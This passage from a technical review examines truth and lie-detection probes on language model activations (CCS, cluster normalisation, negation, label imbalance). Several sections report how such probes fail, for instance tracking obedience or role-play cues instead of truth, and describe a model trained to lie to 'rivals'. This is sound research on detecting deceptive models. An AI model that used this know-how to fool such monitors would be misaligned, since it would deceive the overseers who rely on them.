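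None of these combinations was reliable. Combined principal components avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments. Canavan and colleagues also tried rescaling the directions so that none would dominate because of high variance, but this made the results worse on the mathematics problems with a professor's answer.

### Questions without a factual answer

A good method should also show when a question has no factual answer, or when the model doesn't know the answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 70B with a mix of solutions to GSM8K problems and political claims about what the law or society ought to do, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, correct solutions would score high, incorrect ones low, and political claims in between.

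They measured this with relative confidence, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences among the mathematics solutions:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

G and P are the scores of the mathematics solutions and the political claims, and μ_G and μ_P are their respective averages. The table gives three examples in which each pair of values occurs equally often.

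| Mathematics scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | all 0 | 100% |
| 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 50% |
| 3 and 1 | −1 and −3 | 10% |

The first row shows the ideal result. In the second, the method's outputs are as confident for politics as for mathematics. In the third, the method mainly distinguishes mathematics from politics, although it still ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones.

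Some methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics problems, but every method that worked without labels for the task had a relative confidence below 60%. Canavan and colleagues attribute the worst scores to methods learning, as CCS did, to distinguish mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting instead classified all politically liberal answers as correct.

They concede that such a mixture of questions is unrealistic and that the sharp contrast between the two kinds made some methods more likely to separate them. Some overconfidence is to be expected from CCS, because its loss rewards confidence even on pairs where neither answer is true.

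### Unbalanced answers

All these tests had equal numbers of questions with each answer. In practice one answer may be much more common than the other, for instance when someone searches for rare cases of malicious code. Angsten and Hays (2023) point out in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that mean-centring can then remove the effect of truth along with the effect of wording. Balancing the data in advance requires labels, so a method that depends on balance is not fully unsupervised.

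In the earlier example, true halves lie at +1 along the truth direction and false halves at −1. If "Yes" is right for every question, the "Yes" halves average 1 and the "No" halves average −1, so centring moves them all to 0. This removes the difference between true and false halves, because the "Yes" half is the true one in every pair.

Partial imbalance removes part of the difference. If "Yes" is right for a share r of the questions, the "Yes" halves average 2r − 1 and the "No" halves average 1 − 2r. After centring, the difference between the halves is 4(1 − r) for questions whose answer is "Yes" and −4r for the others, with a variance of 16r(1 − r).

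| Share of questions with the answer "Yes" | Difference when "Yes" is right | Difference when "No" is right | Variance along truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.8 | −3.2 | 2.56 |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

This causes two problems. First, a little noise can push questions with the more common answer across the boundary. Suppose the two groups of differences are 4 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With balanced answers, a probe along the truth direction classifies about 98% of questions correctly. When 90% of the answers are "Yes", it classifies only 66% of the "Yes" questions correctly, though it is almost always right on the "No" questions. The AUROC doesn't change, because the groups are still 4 apart and only the boundary has moved.

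Second, truth becomes less salient when the answers are unbalanced. Suppose the pairs also differ in a distracting feature with a variance of 2. When the answers are balanced, truth has a variance of 4, so the top principal component follows truth. When 90% of the answers are "Yes", truth's variance falls to 1.44, and the top component follows the distracting feature instead. A better boundary can't fix this, because the probe is using the wrong direction.

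Angsten and Hays tested CCS on some of the original models and datasets, discarding questions with one of the answers to create an imbalance. On IMDb, performance fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. AUROC fell as well as accuracy, which suggests that the imbalance made the direction worse and did not just shift the boundary. On RTE, which tests whether one text implies another, performance fell considerably only at 10/90. CCS performed better than they expected on some datasets.

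Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and the top principal component on a version of GSM8K in which each prompt contains a single solution and the method classifies it as correct or incorrect. When all the training solutions were correct, both methods did much worse than with balanced training data, as the argument predicts. Strangely, when all the training solutions were incorrect, both did as well as with balanced data or better.

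The argument applies equally to both cases, so it can't explain the difference between them. But it assumes that all true statements lie at one point and all false ones at another. Centring removes only the average, so if the model represents some incorrect solutions as plausible and others as absurd, they still vary along the truth direction, and a probe could use this variation to find the direction. Correct solutions may vary less. This explanation would fit the results, but Canavan and colleagues did not test it.

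They also tried a more realistic task, in which each example is a sequence of ten computer commands. The malicious sequences download and run a harmful program, and the safe ones don't. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. It was trained on number comparisons, so the balance of safe and malicious sequences could not affect it.

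The other methods had trouble with this task even when the data were balanced, partly because of salient features such as the length of the answer. The groups also differed in authorship, which could have made the task easier. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a probe might separate some of the sequences by author without detecting whether they are harmful.

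One possible remedy is to estimate the labels with a weak classifier, such as the model's own answers, and use those estimates to select a more balanced training set. Canavan and colleagues mention this but did not test it, and they warn that it could fail when a distracting feature is salient or when questions have no clear answer.

### Later tests of probes trained with labels

Labels don't prevent these failures if the training data contain the same coincidences. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined eight earlier probes, most of them trained with labels, on Llama 3.3 70B and two recent Gemma models. They had each model answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then tested whether the probes ranked the correct answers above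 the false ones.

Most of the earlier probes seemed to do well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama. But every false answer and no correct answer came with a role-play instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed the correct answers after the instruction, where the model would not normally give them.

Another test checked whether probes rank correct answers that break the prompt's instructions above wrong answers that follow them. For example, if the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]". The table shows AUROCs on Llama for four of the earlier probes and a new one.

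| What the training examples contrast | Role-play, separate instructions | Role-play, same instruction | Correct versus obedient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and "no" (a single pair) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Instructions to be honest and to be untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Did you lie?", after honest and deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
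| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the last column, all four of the earlier probes score far below 0.5, so they nearly always ranked the obedient answer above the correct one. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on dishonest answers may detect rule-breaking rather than falsehood. Developers train chatbots to be honest, so a dishonest answer also breaks a rule the model has learned to follow.

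Their new probe avoids this because its training data include questions where the model can obey only by answering wrongly. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. The role-play result is better evidence, because the training data contain no role-play. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.9 in both role-play tests on all three models.

Farquhar and colleagues had worried most about probes that track the beliefs of a simulated character. A further test used characters who privately hold a false belief but aren't instructed to express it. Several earlier probes separated truth from the character's belief perfectly, including the one from a single contrast pair and the one from opposite instructions. On these models, obedience caused errors more consistently than simulated belief did. Probes might still track simulated beliefs in other cases, since the test used only beliefs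 that the prompt stated outright.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates the same problem in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a player asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. The true value and the expected answer therefore always differ with a rival but always match with an ally, so a probe trained on truth labels from ally prompts could learn either.

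Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this way until it answered every rival falsely. A probe trained with truth labels on conversations with allies then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals. Its AUROC for the expected answer was 0.994, since the two scores always add up to 1. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the true value. However, this second probe had about twice as much training data, and it may only have detected a copy of the value from the prompt.

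The outcome of ambiguous training is hard to predict. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was. Probes trained only on the models' conversations with allies still ranked the true values of rival conversations fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes for Llama-3.1-8B, one from the prompt under test and one from a reference prompt. Both had scored 100% on conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986.

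A training set that separates truth from several known confounds may still leave others. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect when von Klinski and colleagues separated truth from obedience, a character's belief and the probability of the text. In the role-play test with the same instruction for both answers, its AUROC was 0.171. The probe was tracking some other difference, which they have not identified.

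## Why clustering the pairs is proposed, and how well it works

Random words and other people's opinions can mislead a probe when they are more salient than truth. An experimenter who knows about such a feature can correct for it by sorting the pairs into groups that share the feature's value and mean-centring each group separately. Burns and colleagues already do this for prompt wordings. But nobody can list every distracting feature of a real dataset in advance, so Laurito and colleagues find the groups with a clustering algorithm, a method they call cluster normalisation.

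Cluster normalisation groups the pairs by the average of their two halves. This only prepares the activations, so the experimenter still has to find a direction afterwards, for instance with CCS or the top principal component. Contrastive representation clustering, described earlier, instead sorts the differences within pairs into two groups and uses those groups as its answers.

### How a shared feature gets into the difference

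In the random-word test by Farquhar and colleagues, both halves of a pair ended in the same word. Subtracting one half from the other should cancel that word's contribution, yet probes still identified the word. Laurito and colleagues attribute this to how models represent combinations of features.

A film review has sentiment *s*, which is 1 if positive and −1 if negative. Each half of the pair has an answer word *a*, which is 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and a last word *w*, which is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". A half is true when *a* and *s* match, so its truth is the product *as*. Suppose the model represents sentiment, answer word, last word and truth along separate directions *u*, *v*, *m* and *t*, and the product *aw* along a direction *z*.

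| Feature | Contribution to φ(x) | Difference between the halves | Average of the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer word | a u | 2u | 0 |
| Last word | w v | 0 | w v |
| Sentiment of the review | s m | 0 | s m |
| Truth: answer word × sentiment | as t | 2s t | 0 |
| Answer word × last word | aw z | 2w z | 0 |

The term for the last word cancels, but the term for its product with the answer word does not. Mean-centring removes 2u, which is the same for every pair, and leaves 2s t and 2w z. A probe that looks for the most salient difference will pick out whichever of these is larger. If that is 2w z, the probe sorts reviews by their last word.

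Adding the first and last rows also shows this, since the sum is a(u + w z). The model represents the answer word slightly differently depending on the word that follows it, and this small change is enough to make the following word detectable in the difference.

The explanation requires models to represent such products. Laurito and colleagues cite evidence that models represent the XOR of any two features, which is true when exactly one of the two is true. If the values are written as 1 and −1, XOR is the product with its sign reversed. Representing the product could be useful because any yes-no function of two features is a weighted sum of the features, their product and a constant, so later layers could compute any such function in one linear step.

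The table also shows why the leak is hard to remove. Truth is itself a product of the answer word and a shared feature, so a method that removed every such product would also remove truth.

### Centring each group separately

A small example shows how grouping the pairs can help. Each difference has two numbers. The first is 10, from the wording, plus or minus 3, from the leak. The second is plus or minus 1, from truth.

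| Last word | Right answer | Difference | All pairs centred together | Each last word centred separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | "positive" | (13, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Banana | "negative" | (13, −1) | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Shed | "positive" | (7, 1) | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Shed | "negative" | (7, −1) | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) |

The average over all the pairs is (10, 0). Subtracting it removes the wording but leaves a variance of 9 along the leak and 1 along truth, so the top principal component separates the pairs by their last word and gets half of the answers wrong. The "Banana" pairs average (13, 0) and the "Shed" pairs average (7, 0). Subtracting each group's own average instead removes both the wording and the leak, leaving only the variation along truth.

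The derivation by Laurito and colleagues has one more term, which cluster normalisation does not remove. The model may also represent the product of the last word with truth, asw, along another direction. Laurito and colleagues regard what is left after normalisation as related to knowledge, which is correct, but this term can still cause errors. Along its direction, the "Banana" pairs have the right signs and the "Shed" pairs have the opposite ones. If the term were larger than the one for truth, classifying by the top principal component would get every pair in one group right and every pair in the other wrong, for an overall accuracy of 50%. The size of this term in real models is an open question.

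### The procedure

Cluster normalisation has four steps:

1. Record φ(x+) and φ(x-) for every pair and compute their average, ½[φ(x+) + φ(x-)].
2. Run a clustering algorithm on these averages.
3. Within each cluster c, subtract the average of the x+ activations from each x+ and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the x- activations.
4. Train an unsupervised probe on the result.

For an x+ in cluster c, the third step is

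φ̃(x+) = [φ(x+) − μ_c+] / σ_c+

With only one cluster, this is the same as the normalisation that Burns and colleagues use.

Laurito and colleagues cluster the averages because the answer word, the truth of each half and the leak all cancel in them (see the last column of the first table). The averages keep what the two halves share, including the last word. Clustering the differences would be risky because, if truth were salient there, the clusters would correspond to the answers, and centring each cluster would remove truth.

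The clustering algorithm is HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions of points separated by sparser ones. Unlike k-means, it does not require the number of clusters to be set beforehand, which suits a search for features that nobody has noticed. Laurito and colleagues allow clusters of as few as five pairs. If answers are random, five pairs will all have the same answer one time in 16. Centring such a cluster can remove truth from it, as the previous section's argument about unbalanced answers implies.

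They train on 70% of the pairs and test on the other 30%. They cluster only the training pairs and apply ordinary mean-centring to the test pairs. They do this partly for comparability with the original CCS experiments, and partly because a probe should work on new data and a pair from a different dataset may not belong to any training cluster.

This makes the test more demanding, because the distracting feature is still present in the test data. In the worked example, the test differences are (±3, ±1), so the probe has to ignore the first number. If its direction tilts more than about 18 degrees from truth towards the leak, it will sort the test pairs by their last word. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from a better direction, not from cleaner test data.

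### Results with planted features

The main experiments used layer 24 of Mistral-7B, three quarters of the way through the model, because accuracy in preliminary experiments was higher in the layers from halfway to about 90% of the depth. The CCS figures are averages over 50 probes.

| Planted feature | Method | Ordinary mean-centring | Cluster normalisation | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
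| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

On the reviews with random words, CCS falls 41 points short of the supervised ceiling, and cluster normalisation recovers 24 of them. The top principal component falls 43 points short, and cluster normalisation recovers 30. Plots of the differences are consistent with the explanation, since the two random words dominate the leading principal components after ordinary mean-centring but not after cluster normalisation.

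The results with Alice's opinion are harder to interpret. CCS gains 21 points, which Laurito and colleagues attribute to the removal of her opinion. However, they also report that, before it was removed, her opinion influenced only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B. Removing it should help those few, but seems unlikely to raise the average by 21 points. The clustering may also have grouped pairs by some other shared feature, or the rescaling within clusters may have made training easier.

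The top principal component gains only one point from cluster normalisation. It was already well above chance, so Alice's opinion can't have dominated it. But something still kept it 17 points below the ceiling, and the normalisation did not remove that.

Laurito and colleagues repeated both experiments on Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B, at four depths in each model. With random words, cluster normalisation usually gave better results than ordinary mean-centring. It also tended to do better with Alice's opinion, though by less. It helped somewhat even on the unmodified reviews, which had no added distracting feature.

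The exception was Phi-2, where cluster normalisation made the probes worse in the test with Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Phi-2 may be less capable than the other models, but their own figures give little support to this. When they asked the models directly for the sentiment of unmodified reviews, using the prompt from the random-word test, Phi-2 was right 84% of the time, compared with 51% for both Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B. This comparison is rough, because a score near 50% may only mean that a model favours one answer word, but the failure on Phi-2 still has no good explanation.

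The test with Alice's implied opinion could not show a benefit from clustering, because CCS was already accurate on it with ordinary mean-centring, although Laurito and colleagues consider this test closer to practical use than those where the distracting feature is explicit.

### Where it makes no difference

On CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements, cluster normalisation never changed accuracy by more than one point, whichever of the three prompt wordings was used. Laurito and colleagues say there was no distracting feature to remove. They also say their method cannot distinguish the model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

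But with the default wording, the top principal component's accuracy was well below the supervised ceiling, so the largest difference within the pairs lay along a direction other than truth. Cluster normalisation did not remove this difference. HDBSCAN may have put nearly all the pairs in one cluster. The method would then reduce to ordinary mean-centring, which would explain why the top principal component had the same accuracy, to the nearest point, with all three wordings.

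Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on a harder task, the GSM8K mathematics problems with a professor's answer added. On Llama 3.1 8B, it did not appreciably improve either CCS or the top principal component. They did not run it on their other datasets, so the result covers only one dataset and one model. It still matters, because a professor's opinion about a mathematics problem is more like the distracting features of real data than the word "Banana" is.

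Canavan and colleagues don't explain the result, but their prompt suggests a reason. It includes "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is" and a number, followed by both solutions and the claim that the first is more correct. The two halves of each pair end in "True" and "False". Whether the professor agrees with the first solution is the same in both halves, so it can affect the difference between them as the last word did.

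To remove the leak, HDBSCAN would have to separate the pairs where the professor agrees with the first solution from those where he or she agrees with the second. But the pair averages also vary with the problem, the numbers in it and the style of the solutions, and the professor's agreement may account for little of the variation. In the random-word test, the distracting word is the last one in the prompt, and the experimenters record the activation at the last token, so the averages very likely form two clusters.

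In the first table's notation, the damage comes from z, a feature's direction in the differences, but HDBSCAN has to find v, its direction in the averages. They can differ in strength, so a feature that is very salient in the differences may be barely visible in the averages. A feature that varies gradually, such as how familiar a statement is, may not form clusters however strong it is.

Cluster normalisation is not designed to remove features that already differ between the two halves of a pair, such as the difference in tone between the two answers in COPA. If the model represents tone as opposite values in the two halves, tone cancels in their average, just as truth does. The clustering then can't group pairs by tone, so centring each cluster doesn't remove it.

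### Do pair averages contain the answer?

The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues list this assumption as a possible limitation. They say it seems to hold in practice but may need further investigation, and they report no direct test of it.

There is reason to doubt this. Averaging the two halves of a pair cancels out which half is true but leaves the sentiment of the review, as the third row of the first table shows, and in this task the sentiment is the answer. A model has to compute the sentiment to determine whether "positive" is right, so the average will contain it unless the model has discarded it by the layer and token where the activations are read.

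Other tasks have the same problem. CommonClaim prompts give a question and a proposed answer, then ask whether the answer is true. The model can work this out before it reads "True" or "False", in which case both halves of the pair contain the result.

If HDBSCAN grouped the reviews by sentiment, every pair in a cluster would have the same right answer. The table shows how this would look in the worked example.

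| Last word | Right answer | Difference | Clusters follow sentiment | Clusters follow sentiment and last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | "positive" | (13, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Banana | "negative" | (13, −1) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Shed | "positive" | (7, 1) | (−3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Shed | "negative" | (7, −1) | (−3, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the fourth column, truth has disappeared but the distracting feature is still there, which is worse than not clustering. In the last column, nothing remains for a probe to find. The argument about unbalanced answers also applies within each cluster, so the problem can occur even if the dataset as a whole is perfectly balanced.

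Some clusters must have contained both answers, because otherwise CCS and the top principal component could hardly have reached 77% and 81% accuracy on the reviews with random words. The gains on unmodified reviews are also encouraging, because without a planted feature, the clustering might have grouped those reviews by sentiment instead.

These results leave open that the averages contain some information about sentiment. The method only needs each cluster to contain a reasonable mix of answers, so this information does no harm as long as the clusters follow something else, such as a random word at the end of the prompt. The random-word test is a favourable case, because the random word is likely to be much more prominent in the averages than the answer.

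If the clusters partly separate the pairs by answer, centring each cluster removes part of the variance along truth. For example, if 90% of the pairs in one cluster have the answer "positive" and 90% of those in another have the answer "negative", centring reduces that variance to 36% of its original value. Truth may then be less salient than another feature that centring has not removed. This might explain some of the remaining gap between cluster normalisation and the supervised ceiling.

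Even a cluster with a single answer may contain some information about truth. This seems to have been the case when Canavan and colleagues trained probes only on incorrect solutions. But probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse, so it would be unwise to rely on that information being there.

The assumption is easy to check with labels. One test is to train a supervised probe to predict the answer from the pair averages, where an accuracy near 50% would support the strict form of the assumption. A more relevant test is to count how often each answer occurs in each cluster. Unsupervised methods are meant for questions without labels, where neither test is possible, but IMDb and CommonClaim both have labels, and a check on them would show how serious the problem is.

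### Distracting features that correlate with truth

The features planted in these tests were random, so they were uncorrelated with the right answer. In real data, an expert is usually right more than half the time, so clusters that follow the expert's opinion will be unbalanced even if the averages contain no trace of the answer itself.

Suppose half of the reviews are positive and Alice judges a share r of each kind correctly. If the clusters follow her verdict exactly, her verdict is correct for a share r of the pairs in each cluster, and the calculation for unbalanced answers applies. Centring shrinks the differences along truth where Alice is right and enlarges them where she is wrong. In the worked example, the variance along truth falls from 1 to 4r(1 − r), which is 0.64 if she is right 80% of the time and 0.36 if she is right 90% of the time. The more reliable Alice is, the less variance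 along truth remains, and it falls to zero if she is always right.

For values of r in between, the method is attractive. A share r of the remaining variance comes from the pairs where Alice is wrong, which separate truth from her opinion. If her opinion leaks into the differences with a size of ±3, as the last word did, and she is right 80% of the time, then with ordinary mean-centring the top principal component follows her opinion and is 80% accurate. With cluster normalisation, only truth is left in the differences, so a probe could in principle answer every question correctly, including those that Alice gets wrong.

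Real activations contain other features too. Suppose one of them has a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to both truth and Alice. If Alice is right 80% of the time, the remaining variance of truth is 0.64, and the top principal component still finds it. If she is right 90% of the time, the remaining variance is only 0.36, so the top component follows the unrelated feature and is 50% accurate. Ordinary mean-centring would have been 90% accurate, because it would have followed Alice. An experimenter who knew that Alice was usually right could notice the failure, because the new probe would match her answers only half the time. This check isn't available when nobody has identified the distracting feature.

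## Whether a truth direction survives changes of wording and context

A direction that represents truth should still separate true statements from false ones when the prompt changes in ways that don't affect the model's knowledge. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" are both true, so a probe should classify both as true. Many probes don't, including the supervised ones that Levinstein and Herrmann tested on negated facts. Later studies explain much of this failure and test two harder cases: statements that follow other relevant statements, and models trained to give wrong answers.

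### Why probes fail on negated statements

Marks and Tegmark compared statements like "The city of Paris is in France" with their negations in Llama-2-13B. In early layers, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two sets, so true positive statements are on the same side as false negated ones. Further on, these directions are at right angles, and in later layers they align. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first represents whether the city and the country are closely associated, and only later whether the statement is true.

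Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the activations with a simple formula. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be 1 for a positive statement and −1 for a negated one. Then

φ(x) ≈ μ + τ t_G + τπ t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for positive statements and from true to false for negated ones.

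| Statement | Truth: τ | Polarity: π | Product: τπ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The product is 1 exactly when the sentence names the right country, so for these sentences t_P matches the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark proposed.

The formula also explains the three stages. On positive statements alone, the difference of means is 2(t_G + t_P), while true and false negated statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P). The dot product of these two vectors is

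2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_P is longer than t_G, the result is negative, and the probe classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the two are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_G is longer, it classifies them correctly. Training on equal numbers of positive and negated statements avoids the problem, because the t_P terms cancel and the difference of means becomes 2t_G.

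Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from labelled statements on six topics, using activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, and tested them on a topic left out of training. The general direction was accurate on both positive and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction was accurate on positive statements but almost always wrong on negated ones. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B. Their classifier based on these directions was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate at detecting lies the model generated in more realistic scenarios. Logistic regression did about as well on new topics but worse on new types of sentence and on the lies. CCS did worse than both, even on new topics.

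Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the relative size of the two directions depends on the layer. They trained probes on positive statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers t_G explained more than t_P, and the probes transferred well to negated statements.

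Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. This seems right for simple facts in this model. A failure on negated statements at one layer is therefore weak evidence about whether the model represents truth at another.

Whether a truth direction survives rewording also depends on model size. Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter version they separated in the same direction for both. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, that study found that probes transferred well across simple logical changes such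 as negation, but less well to broad question-answering benchmarks.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports that the problem persists in the base versions of two newer models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, before any training as chatbots. Probes trained on negated statements separated true from false ones perfectly, so the activations did contain the information. But a probe trained on simple positive statements scored false negated statements higher than true ones on average, by 1.28 standard deviations for OLMo 2 and 1.43 for Apertus. The models themselves answered "False" almost every time, and Apertus was more inclined to accept false negated statements than true ones. Fine-tuning on example answers corrected the models' answers, and the probes trained on negated statements remained perfect throughout.

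### Finding truth and polarity without labels

Bürger and colleagues needed labels to estimate their two directions. Schouten and Bloem searched for the same structure without labels by extending their eigenproblem from pairs to groups of four. Each group contains the four statements about one city, as in the table above. Truth, polarity, and whether the country is right all vary within a group. Each property has one value in two statements and the opposite value in the other two, so all three cancel when the four activations are added. They looked for the directions whose variance shrinks most in this sum.

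In layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, the first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated correct countries from incorrect ones, and the third separated positive statements from negated ones. The second corresponds to t_P, so the replication supports Bürger and colleagues' account. The three directions are at right angles, as Schouten and Bloem note, but this isn't evidence about the model, because the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen that way.

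The result is encouraging for unsupervised methods because truth came first. But the groups contain three balanced contrasts by design, and their order depends only on their relative strength. At an early layer, where t_P is stronger than t_G, the country might well come first. Someone without labels would then have three candidate directions and couldn't tell from the eigenvalues which was truth. They could identify polarity, because they know which sentences contain "not". Truth is harder to distinguish from whether the country is right, because both are unknown without labels and they differ only in whether adding "not" reverses the order.

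*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses the same four-way design with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. On its curated pairs, a single direction found without training a probe reached an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a full linear probe. One direction therefore captured most but not all of the information about truth.

### Does training on negations improve steering?

If adding negated statements to the training data removes the association between city and country, it should also give a better direction for steering. Marks and Tegmark tested this in the steering experiment described earlier, using false statements about Spanish words. The table uses the same scale, from 0 for no effect to 1 for full effect.

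| Training statements | Model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 13B | 0.77 | 0.13 | – |
| Cities and their negations | 13B | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| "Larger than" | 13B | 0.71 | 0.28 | – |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 13B | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Cities | 70B | 0.58 | 0.55 | – |
| Cities and their negations | 70B | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| "Larger than" | 70B | 0.67 | 0.61 | – |
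| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 70B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Adding negated statements improved every direction trained on statements about cities. Adding "smaller than" statements did not help, and in the 13B model it greatly weakened the effect, even though it made the probes more accurate on the same Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for this. The advantage of the difference of means is also much smaller in the 70B model, where every direction in the table had an effect between 0.89 and 1.03 when they pushed true statements towards false.

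These tests can't show that a direction steers truth rather than association, because all the statements about Spanish words were positive. For a positive statement, pushing along t_P is meant to have the same effect as pushing along t_G. This might also explain why the direction from likely and unlikely text steered so well, which puzzled Marks and Tegmark. In Llama-2-70B, the probability of a statement correlates with its truth at 0.95 for the Spanish words but at −0.89 for their negations. Steering the negated statements would distinguish the two explanations. A direction for truth should still make the model accept false statements, while one for association or probability should either push it the wrong way or make it reject fewer true statements only by accident.

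### What consistency shows about harmful and safe statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applies CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements. In some pairs one statement negates the other, while in others the wording differs more, as in "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", so the CCS probe gives four probabilities per pair. We write S+ and S− for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and H+ and H− for the harmful one.

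A consistent probe should treat accepting the safe statement like rejecting the harmful one, so S+ should be close to H−, and S− close to H+. The first measure, polar consistency, is

PC = ½[(S+ − H−)² + (S− − H+)²] · sign(S+ − H+) · sign(H− − S−)

The two signs make the result negative if the probe favours the safe statement with one answer word and the harmful statement with the other. The second measure, the contradiction index, is large if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

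CI = S+ H+ + S− H−

Values near zero are supposed to be good for both measures. The first four rows of the table are examples from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the last row follows from the formulas.

| Case | S+ | S− | H+ | H− | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
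| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear preference | 0 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Outputs 0 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have almost the same scores because exchanging the safe and harmful statements leaves both formulas unchanged. The measures can therefore show that a probe treats the two statements as opposites, but not which one it accepts. A probe can also score well without distinguishing them, as the last row shows. Sadiekh and colleagues also report how accurately the probe separates safe from harmful statements, which rules out the case in the last row. But accuracy can't establish which side the model accepts either, because CCS doesn't determine the probe's sign.

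The 16 models tested had between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. Among models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probe separated the statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Models with instruction tuning or other relevant fine-tuning generally had higher accuracy and better scores on both measures.

Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" as a control changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average in the larger models. The negated pairs and the more freely worded ones differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 on these measures. So the scores depend on the meaning of "not" and not just on an extra word in the sentence. "Not" appeared in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so a probe couldn't have separated them well just by detecting it.

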